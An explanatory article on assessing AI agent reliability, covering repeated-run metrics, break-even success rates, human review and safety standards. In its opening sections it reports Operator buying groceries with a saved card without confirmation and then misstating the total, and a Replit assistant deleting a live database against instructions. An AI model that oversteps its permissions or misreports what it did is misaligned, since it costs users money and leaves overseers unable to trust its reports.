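# Judging whether an AI agent is reliable enough for a task, and when it will be

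## What makes an agent reliable enough for a task

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, with little or no human help. Its reliability is how dependably it succeeds over repeated attempts, under changed conditions and across the different cases that the task involves. Before a company hands work to an agent, someone has to judge whether it will succeed often enough. That judgement draws on measurement, statistics, ideas from safety engineering and a comparison with the people who do the work now. It can also go out of date, because an agent that isn't reliable enough this year may be next year.

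### The Operator purchase of 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked inside its own web browser. It took a screenshot, reasoned about the next step, clicked or typed, and repeated the process. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind Operator, reported an 87% success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of mostly simple errands on live websites. The model did worse on harder benchmarks. It scored 58.1% on WebArena, where people scored 78.2%, and 38.1% on OSWorld, which covers the use of a whole desktop computer and where people scored 72.4%.

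Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post tried Operator for a week soon afterwards. It booked him a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but got a date wrong on a calendar. According to his account, republished by the NZ Herald, he also asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let it search, he logged it in to grocery services that held his credit card details. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, and Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Tip, delivery and fees brought the bill to $31.43. Fowler had left his computer by then and learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator wrongly reported the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms from AI systems, classifies the event as unintentional.

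OpenAI trained its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before buying anything. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the product's safety report, Operator asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation across 607 test tasks. OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday prompts and counted 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

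One purchase can't show how common such purchases were, and Operator was an early product, so the published figures are more useful than the anecdote. Whether 92% is a good rate depends on what happens in the other 8%. A missed confirmation matters far more when the agent is using a saved credit card than when it is drafting an email. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses the egg purchase alongside two other cases: a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against instructions, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. It reports that internal assessments had found the system capable in all three cases.

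### Agents, tasks and runs

An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and the software around it, called the scaffold (some developers call it a harness). The scaffold gives the model tools and memory, carries out the actions it selects, and feeds the results back to it in a loop until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who build tests of agents, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A success rate therefore applies to that combination, and a company that changes either part has a new agent to test.

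A task is a piece of work with defined inputs and a success check, meaning the criteria for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The check should be based on the state of the world, not the agent's closing message. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the check should confirm that the reservation exists in the airline's database. Anthropic's rule of thumb for good criteria is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on the same attempt. Checks can be wrong too. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was once marked as failing a test task after it found a loophole in the task's airline policy and got the customer a better result than the test designers had foreseen.

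A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the task's criteria.

### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

Agents often act differently when given the same task twice, although people expect a computer program to do the same thing each time. A language model writes by drawing each next fragment of text from a set of probabilities, so two runs can diverge at any point, and a small difference early on leads the agent to open different pages and click on different things. Developers can make the model choose the most likely fragment every time, but some variation remains, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers.

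In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent with GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, attempt each task in the OSWorld benchmark ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. By then, they note, the best agents were solving more OSWorld tasks than the human baseline, so the benchmark, on which Operator had scored 38.1%, no longer showed that agents lacked ability.

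They then looked for the causes. Removing randomness from three smaller models improved two of them and made the third worse, and for all three the share of tasks solved in three runs out of three stayed well below the single-run success rate. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the three-out-of-three share of an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. Clearer instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the same share for the GPT-5 agent rose from 45% to 58%. They took the clarifications from the scripts that graded the runs, so the instructions were better than most users could write. Still, the result means that the wording of the task was partly to blame. If an instruction has two reasonable readings, the agent can follow a different one on each run. Even a clear instruction leaves it a choice of methods, some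 more fragile than others.

In a small example OpenAI published, Operator's success rate differed with the prompt. The agent had to find a London concert hall that met a list of requirements. It succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and mentioned the website's filters, and in 3 of 10 when it did not. Both rates are rough, because each comes from only ten attempts and OpenAI chose its examples to show known strengths and weaknesses.

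### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can do it, and reliable if people can count on it to do it. Pass@k measures capability as the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures reliability as the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick the working solution out of several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed pass^k because an agent that gets an ordinary request right on only one try in three is no use to a customer.

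Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs. Over three runs, the chance that all succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 98%. Over ten runs of the same agent, the figures are about 6% and almost 100%. Someone who can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one can use the higher figure, but someone whose agent sends payments can't rely on it.

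The example assumes the same 75% on every task, but real agents are more uneven. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If an agent's failures fall on a fixed and recognisable group of cases, a company can send those cases to people. Otherwise, it has to check everything or accept the errors.

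An average can also hide a kind of case that the agent handles badly. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 recent models industrial quality-control projects in which an intermediate result either permitted the next analysis or ruled it out. The agents took the right route in 92% of the decisions where they should have continued, but in only 19% of the matched decisions where they should have stopped or changed course. They often went wrong even when they had identified the problem. In 201 of the 272 stopping decisions where the agent had reported a correct diagnostic value, it still took the wrong route. The scoring is strict, because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the final report leaves it out. The standard instructions also did not mention that stopping was allowed. Explicit permission raised one model from 23% to 79%, but the other 12 stayed below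 half. An agent like this will still have a respectable overall success rate in a job where most cases call for continuing.

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a set of properties separate from accuracy: whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with disturbances, signals when it is likely to fail, and keeps the damage small when it does. They measure these properties with twelve metrics. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found only small gains in overall reliability, though accuracy had risen quickly. Because they measure consistency separately from accuracy, an agent that fails the same task every time gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes, so that score can supplement a success rate but not replace it.

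One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would stop failing, which would make the distinction pointless. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that this could happen in *New Paper*, their essay for general readers. They estimate that unpredictable failures would cease to matter in unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. The threshold is their judgement; they did not measure it, and much office work has lower stakes.

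Engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents in general do not fit this definition, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, users may ask for anything, and the surrounding software keeps changing. Each of these difficulties is smaller for a single, bounded task, because a company can specify what counts as a wrong decision, has records of the cases that come in, and controls many of the systems the agent would work in. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether an agent is reliable enough for a particular task than whether it is reliable in general.

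### The deployment test

In an invented example, a company handles 200 disputes a week from suppliers about their invoices. A clerk compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, decides what the company owes, and answers the supplier. A skilled clerk needs 30 minutes for a case, which costs $25 in labour, and clerks reach the correct result 97% of the time. Each week, the work takes 100 hours, costs $5,000 in labour, and produces six wrong results on average.

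The company can decide whether to use an agent for this work by answering five questions. If it decides against using one, it will have a sixth question to answer.

1. What success rate does the task require? This is the required reliability, the lowest success rate at which giving the task to the agent is acceptable. It depends on what errors cost and on who catches them. An agent with a 90% success rate would get 20 disputes a week wrong. That may be tolerable if a clerk reviews each draft before it goes out, and quite unacceptable if the agent releases payments by itself.
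2. What success rate does the agent show? The company needs repeated runs on many different disputes, including those in which the right answer is to refuse payment.
3. How long a task can the agent handle? Longer tasks generally give it more chances to go wrong, and a dispute takes a clerk half an hour.
4. How do people do on the same work? The clerks' 97% is a fair comparison only if the company judges clerks and agent on similar cases by the same criteria.
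5. Will the result hold outside the test? Suppliers write unclear emails, and the company's software changes.
6. If the agent falls short now, when will it pass? The answer decides whether the company should wait, redesign the work or keep its clerks on it.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a statistical model predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR, which publishes the best-known estimates, warns that the time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works or can run by itself. METR estimated the GPT-5 agent's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, more than four times the length of an invoice dispute. But METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a prediction of 50% success is little help to a company whose clerks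 are right 97% of the time.

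## Setting the success rate that a task requires

To find how reliable an agent must be, a company compares the average cost per case with a person and with the agent, including the cost of mistakes. If the company's clerks are right 97% of the time, a cheap agent may be acceptable at a lower rate, because it can save enough money to pay for some extra mistakes. But an agent whose mistakes do more damage than a clerk's may have to beat 97%.

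### The break-even rate

Let c_A be the agent's cost per case and c_H the person's. Let p and p_H be their success rates, and let L be the loss from a wrong result that nobody catches in time. The average cost of a case is then:

- with the agent: c_A + (1 − p)L
- with the person: c_H + (1 − p_H)L

The agent is worth using when its total is lower. Rearranging gives the break-even formula:

p > p_H − (c_H − c_A)/L

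The fraction is the saving per case divided by the loss per error. This is the number of extra errors per case that the saving can offset.

Suppose the invoice agent costs $3 a case and the clerk $25, and a wrong result costs the company $1,100 on average in overpayments, late fees and staff time. The $22 saved on each case covers the cost of 0.02 extra errors. The clerks are right 97% of the time, so the agent breaks even at a 95% success rate. At 95%, the agent gets ten of the 200 disputes each week wrong, and the clerks would get six wrong. The four extra errors cost $4,400, which is what the company saves on 200 cases.

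If a wrong result costs $10,000, the saving covers only 0.0022 extra errors per case, and the required success rate rises to 96.8%. If a wrong result costs only $100, the required rate is 75%. The rate approaches 97% as errors get more expensive, because the saving covers fewer of them, but it never exceeds 97% as long as the agent is cheaper than the clerk.

L is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. It is an average over different kinds of error, and wrongly approving a payment does not cost the same as wrongly refusing one. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) assigns separate costs to the fraud that software lets through and the legitimate payments that it blocks.

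A company that can't estimate L can still calculate the value at which its decision would change. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calls this the break-even defect cost. In the symbols above, it is (c_H − c_A)/(p_H − p). An invoice agent with a 90% success rate makes seven more errors per 100 cases than a clerk, so it saves money only if an error costs less than $22/0.07, or about $314. The company may not know whether an error costs $900 or $1,500, but it can probably tell that it costs more than $314.

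Lijo applied the same calculation, in minutes, to an experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The researchers had picked a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some advice on prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without GPT-4, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using GPT-4 on this task therefore saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to correct.

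### When an agent has to beat the person

The formula assumes that an error costs the same whoever makes it. If the agent's errors cost L_A and the person's L_H, the condition becomes:

p > 1 − [(c_H − c_A) + (1 − p_H)L_H]/L_A

If the average error costs $1,100 when a clerk makes it and $2,200 when the agent does, the agent needs a success rate of 97.5%, which is higher than the clerks' own. In this example, the required rate exceeds 97% once the agent's average error costs more than about $1,833.

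An agent's errors can do more harm because they are harder to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks could document their agents, ranks twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. Writing a draft is fully reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible. If a clerk's mistaken decision waits a day for the next payment batch, someone may notice it in time. An agent with permission to pay immediately leaves no time for that, so it needs a higher success rate than it would need for writing drafts.

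An agent's errors can also come all at once, because every copy has the same weaknesses, whereas clerks tend to make different mistakes on different days. A new invoice layout could make the agent misread the total in every dispute with a large supplier. Even if the agent makes no more errors a year than the clerks, 60 wrong payments in one week can do more harm than six a week for ten weeks. Hsu and colleagues raise a related concern about banks that build many agents on one platform, where a single set of over-broad permissions would affect all of them.

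Errors can also harm people outside the company. A small supplier that isn't paid may be unable to pay its own staff, and the company's accounts don't show that loss. Adding it to L raises the cost of errors by both clerks and the agent, so the required success rate only moves closer to 97%. The required rate rises further if suppliers find an agent's mistakes harder to contest, or if the company accepts that it should not expose others to new risks to save itself money.

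### How review lowers the bar

Now suppose a colleague reads each of the agent's drafts before it goes out. This takes six minutes, costs $5 and catches 80% of the errors. A clerk redoes the cases that the reviewer catches, at the usual $25 and with the usual 97% success rate, so a redone case costs $25 + 0.03 × $1,100 = $58 on average. The average cost of an error by the agent falls from $1,100 to:

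0.8 × $58 + 0.2 × $1,100 = $266.40

The agent and its reviewer together cost $8 + (1 − p) × $266.40 per case, where p is the agent's success rate. A clerk working alone costs $58, including the clerk's own errors. The two amounts are equal when the agent fails in about 19% of cases, so review lowers the required success rate from 95% to about 81%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time costs about $35 per case with review, compared with $113 without it.

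An agent that only just passes this bar still lets more errors through than the clerks do. At 81%, about eight wrong results a week get past the reviewer. The comparison also favours the agent because it assumes nobody reviews the clerks' work, though the same colleague could. That would cut the clerks' cost from $58 to about $38 a case, and the agent would then need a success rate of about 89% to match them. The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which the reviewer sends back a correct draft.

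People don't have to review every case if the agent can flag the doubtful ones. Two agents with almost the same success rate can need quite different amounts of staff time for review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

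### What reviewers miss

A catch rate of 80% is optimistic compared with published studies. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. With a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, the invoice agent needs a success rate of about 94%, only slightly lower than with no review.

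People often don't notice that they are missing things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and those who overlooked a defect were often highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks. A clerk who has handled invoices for years may catch more errors than the participants in these studies did.

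The catch rate is also likely to fall as the agent improves. Lijo models a reviewer who checks each draft only as long as it is worth the time. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if found, and ten hours to fix if the reviewer misses it. Checking is then not worth the time when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. At any higher error rate, the reviewer misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts. The reviewer therefore catches about 92% of errors when 10% of drafts contain one, but only about 58% when 2% do. Anyone who measures a catch rate on a weak agent and applies it to a better one will set the required success rate too low.

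Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs, each with nine financial figures. He planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Every error it missed was in a figure it had not looked up. The experiment used one model and 40 drafts, and it changed the error rate the reviewer was told, not the true rate. Psychologists have found that people also miss more targets when targets are rare.

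Companies can measure the catch rate in their own work. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers wrong proposals, with a block that stops those actions from taking effect. They also suggest checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. If the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would treat the agent as working without approval. In the invoice example, this would return the required success rate to about 95%.

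### What checking costs

Checking can also take too long to be worth it. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do each task in one set from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. According to Lijo, reviewing the result took 109 minutes, or 27% of that time. If people review every output, GPT-5 can make the work at most about 3.6 times faster, even if it never makes a mistake. For a 30-minute dispute, 27% is about eight minutes, so the assumed six minutes is plausible.

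It is less plausible if the reviewer has to reopen the invoice, the order and the delivery record and decide the case from scratch. At 30 minutes per review, the agent and its reviewer cost $28 a case, more than the clerk's $25. The company would be paying for fewer errors and saving no labour. Review by a second AI agent can also be wasteful. Lijo compared a stronger model working alone with a cheaper model whose drafts the stronger model reviewed. Over 20 sets of filings, no errors got through either way, but the reviewed version cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

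A reviewer who replaces the agent's answers can make the results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that passing a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases.

Under the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), reviewing a result is better than accepting it without review when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the result is right, r is the chance that it is wrong after review, c is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from a wrong result. By the same reasoning, a $5 review that catches 80% of errors in the invoice example saves more than it costs when the success rate is below 99.4%.

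| Arrangement | Success rate if an error costs $1,100 | Success rate if an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone matches an unreviewed clerk | 95% | 96.8% |
| Agent with a reviewer who catches 80% matches an unreviewed clerk | 81% | 86% |
| Agent with a reviewer who catches 30% matches an unreviewed clerk | 94% | 96% |
| Reviewer who catches 80% stops being worth the cost | 99.4% | 99.9% |

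### Levels based on severity

Safety engineers set the required level by how bad a failure would be. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels for safety functions, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. Engineers typically choose the level by asking how badly people could be hurt, how often the danger arises and whether people could get away. For a function that has to act only occasionally, the bands are:

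| Safety integrity level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Equivalent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

Aviation also grades failures by severity. Its best-known target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but regulators allow minor faults to be far more frequent.

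The principle applies well to agents. A company can set separate limits on how often an invoice agent writes a clumsy reply, gets an amount wrong or sends money to a fraudster's account. The numbers are harder to apply. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but software fails for other reasons, and IEC 61508 deals with software failures mainly by prescribing how to develop and test the software. An agent's errors often come from situations that nobody foresaw, and showing that it meets one of the stricter levels takes a very large number of tests.

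Aircraft also reach their reliability target through independent backups. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. Two copies of one language model are likely to misread the same invoice, so a second copy adds much less protection. Strict reliability targets therefore suit the safeguards around an agent better than the agent itself. For example, ordinary software can enforce a $500 payment limit very dependably, even if the agent often gets the amount wrong.

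### Minimum results in finance and in law

Hsu and colleagues apply this kind of thinking to banks. In April 2026 the US banking agencies left agents out of their guidance on managing model risk, and banks have no common way of stating what an agent can be trusted to do. Hsu and colleagues propose giving each agent an Agent Reliability Profile, limited to the claim that the agent works reliably for specified kinds of action, in a specified setting, with a specified degree of independence and under specified controls.

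The bank would set minimum results, called floors, before the test runs begin, so it could not choose ones it already knows its agent meets. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average. The proposal also rejects a single composite score, because strong results in one area could hide a serious failure in another. The break-even formula allows this trade, since enough small successes can offset any failure that has been assigned a cost. A company could use floors for failures that it thinks no number of successes can offset, and the formula for the rest.

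One of the draft's examples is an agent that investigates alerts about possible money laundering and recommends what to do. The agent's floors include never trying to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, and never inventing facts in its drafts. It must also recognise cases outside its remit at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", for which the example gives no figure. The profile lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the controls change materially. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried profiles on real deployments, which they name as the next step.

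The EU AI Act doesn't set a number either. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A company that buys a high-risk system would get an accuracy figure from the provider, but would still have to decide whether that figure is high enough for the work.

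These duties do not apply yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the requirements for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. These dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III covers areas such as recruitment and creditworthiness, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that settles invoice disputes between companies would probably fall outside both lists.

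### Is 99% enough?

Rabanser and colleagues ask for three to five "nines" (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes work without supervision, which happens to match the top two levels of the safety standard IEC 61508. An agent that handles 200 disputes a week would make about two errors a week at 99%, ten a year at 99.9%, and one in ten years at 99.999%. Rabanser and colleagues expect each additional nine to be as hard to achieve as the one before.

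On economic grounds, much work needs a far lower success rate. The company accepts that its clerks get 3% of disputes wrong. If nobody currently does the work, the bar can be even lower, because the agent only has to be better than leaving the work undone. It then pays for itself when its success rate p > (L + c_A)/(V + L), where V is the value of a correct result. For example, the company might use the agent to check small invoices that no clerk has time for. If a correct answer is worth $20, a wrong one costs $20 and each attempt costs $3, the agent only needs a success rate above 57.5%.

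Both views can be right, because they are mostly about different work. Rabanser and colleagues allow a "discount" for tools whose output someone reviews, and they contrast a coding assistant that suggests a bad variable name with an agent running an industrial plant. Lijo's model gives a rough idea of when a task starts to need a success rate with several nines. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, unchecked work at 99.9% makes sense when a missed error takes up no more than about 83 hours of someone's time. At 99.999%, the limit is more than 8,000 hours, or about four working years. Invoice disputes, at $1,100 an error, are well below either limit.

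The harder disagreement is over whether anyone can know L in advance. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the agent's errors costs $1 million, and the clerks never make such errors. This adds $1,000 to the average cost of the agent's errors and raises the success rate required of an unreviewed agent from 95% to about 97.4%. At ten errors a week, the company could expect the first such loss after about two years, and until then it would still calculate 95% from its records. Unpredictable failures are therefore a problem for the economic argument even in ordinary office work. The company can demand a higher success rate, but limiting how much the agent can pay out would address the danger more directly.

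## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

Researchers run an agent several times on each test case and count the successes, because a single run can't show whether the agent would succeed on the same case next time. The counts give an average success rate, which the company with the invoice disputes can compare with its required 95%. They also show whether the agent fails repeatedly on the same cases or occasionally on all of them.

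### Estimating pass^k

Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed, from n runs of that task, c of them successful:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the c successful runs. The fraction is the share of groups of k runs that contain no failure. Researchers compute it for each task and average the results over all tasks.

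Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs on one task. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 28 contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%. Of the 45 possible groups of eight runs, only one contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8^8).

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy for a single task. If the true success rate per run is 80%, ten runs produce an estimate of 0% in 32% of tests, 2.2% in 30%, 20% in 27% and 100% in 11%. These estimates average 17%, the correct value. Testing many tasks or making many more runs than k removes most of the noise.

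A common shortcut is to raise the observed success rate to the power k, or (c/n)^k, but this estimate is too high on average. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 8, it gives 17%, which looks more sensible. The correct value for an agent with a true success rate of 80% is also 17%, but the shortcut averages 29% over many tests of ten runs.

### Why tasks must not be pooled

A more serious mistake is to pool the results from all tasks and raise the overall success rate to the power k. This treats every task as equally hard for the agent. As METR's results for GPT-5 showed, an agent may always solve about a third of its tasks, never solve another third and vary on the rest. Suppose the success rates in these groups are 100%, 0% and 50%. The overall rate is 50%, so pooling gives a pass^8 of 0.5^8, or 0.4%. The true pass^8 is just over 33%, because the agent succeeds in all eight runs on the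 third of tasks that it always solves. Pooling gives a figure that is too low unless the agent has the same success rate on every task.

The 0.4% is the chance that the agent succeeds on eight tasks picked at random. A supplier's dispute normally reaches the company only once, so the number of errors a week depends on the average success rate, not on pass^k. But a pass^k much higher than the pooled figure indicates that the errors are concentrated in certain cases.

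Suppose the company runs the invoice agent ten times on each of 100 old disputes and finds a success rate of 90%, which is too low for the agent to work without review. When the company sorts the results by kind of dispute, it finds that the agent succeeds 98% of the time on disputes about prices, which make up 60% of the work, and 78% of the time on everything else. The agent could take the 120 price disputes a week and the clerks could take the other 80. Together they would make about five errors a week, compared with the six the clerks usually make on their own.

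This only works if someone can tell what kind of dispute it is before the agent starts. The company should also repeat the test on new price disputes, because the highest score among several groups is often partly due to luck.

### A ranking that changes with repetition

The choice of measure can change which agent looks best. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox-Bench, a set of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, and a missing or extra change counts as a failure. The researchers ran 18 models 20 times on each task. These are the six with the highest average success rates:

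| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth by average success rate but second by the number of tasks it solved every time. GPT-5.4 would make fewer errors if one agent had to do all the work, but Astra would suit a company that could recognise the tasks Astra fails and give them to someone else. Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved were possible. Kimi K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have solved at least 116 of those 147.

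Li and colleagues report pass^20 using the shortcut (c/n)^k. This gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 31%, though it solved only 25% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Their figure for Opus 5, 47.53%, equals the share of tasks it solved in every run, so the published values may not be fully comparable. Opus 5 and Astra rank first and second by either method.

Many failures looked like successes. In 67% of the failed runs examined, which came from 12 models, the agent had made a change, ended the conversation normally and received no error message from its last tool. A company that looked only for error messages would miss these failures.

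The simulated customer may cause some of the failures. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of a sample of its replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The simulated customer is also more cooperative than many real ones, because it never changes its mind or misremembers a detail.

### Making an agent more consistent

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues traced the inconsistency of computer-use agents to chance, unclear instructions and the choice of method. They also tried several remedies, with uneven results.

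One approach was to have the agent write a plan once and follow it in every run. This added little to what removing randomness had achieved. A fixed plan makes an agent repeat the same approach, which helps only if the plan is sound. Plans based on earlier runs, including what had gone wrong in them, worked better for some models. After two rounds of revision, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 58% to 65%. Kimi K2.5 rose from 38% to 42%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 67% to 66%.

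Feedback during the task had the largest effect. A simulated user told the agent what was wrong with a failed attempt and let it try again, up to five times. The share of tasks Kimi K2.5 completed in all three runs rose from 36% to 63%. When the user said only that the attempt had failed, the share rose to 50%. Both figures are optimistic for real work, because the simulated user learned of each failure from the benchmark's grading.

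To compare two versions of an agent, they count the tasks that change status. Let b be the number of tasks that only the new version solves in every run, and c the number that only the old version does. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, uses:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the versions were equally good. Suppose the invoice company rewrites the agent's instructions, and 14 disputes become consistently correct while four are no longer consistently correct. The result is 100/18, or 5.6, which is good evidence of an improvement. With seven gains and two losses, it would be only 2.8, so the company would need to test more disputes.

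### Twelve reliability metrics

Rabanser and colleagues measure more than repeated success. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, with two to four metrics for each. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task, averaged over tasks |
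| Consistency | Types of action | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in their mix of actions (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average number of edits that turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities divided by their mean |
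| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool failures ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate with renamed fields and new data formats ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success rate with reworded instructions ÷ normal success rate, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among tasks with similar stated confidence |
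| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, among tasks with a violation |

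An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on a task scores 0.36 for outcome consistency, calculated as (2 × 0.8 − 1)². It scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Princeton University's *Methodology* page still gives an older formula, which the researchers corrected because it scored every task with mixed results as zero. The page also sets the severity of a violation at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

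The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

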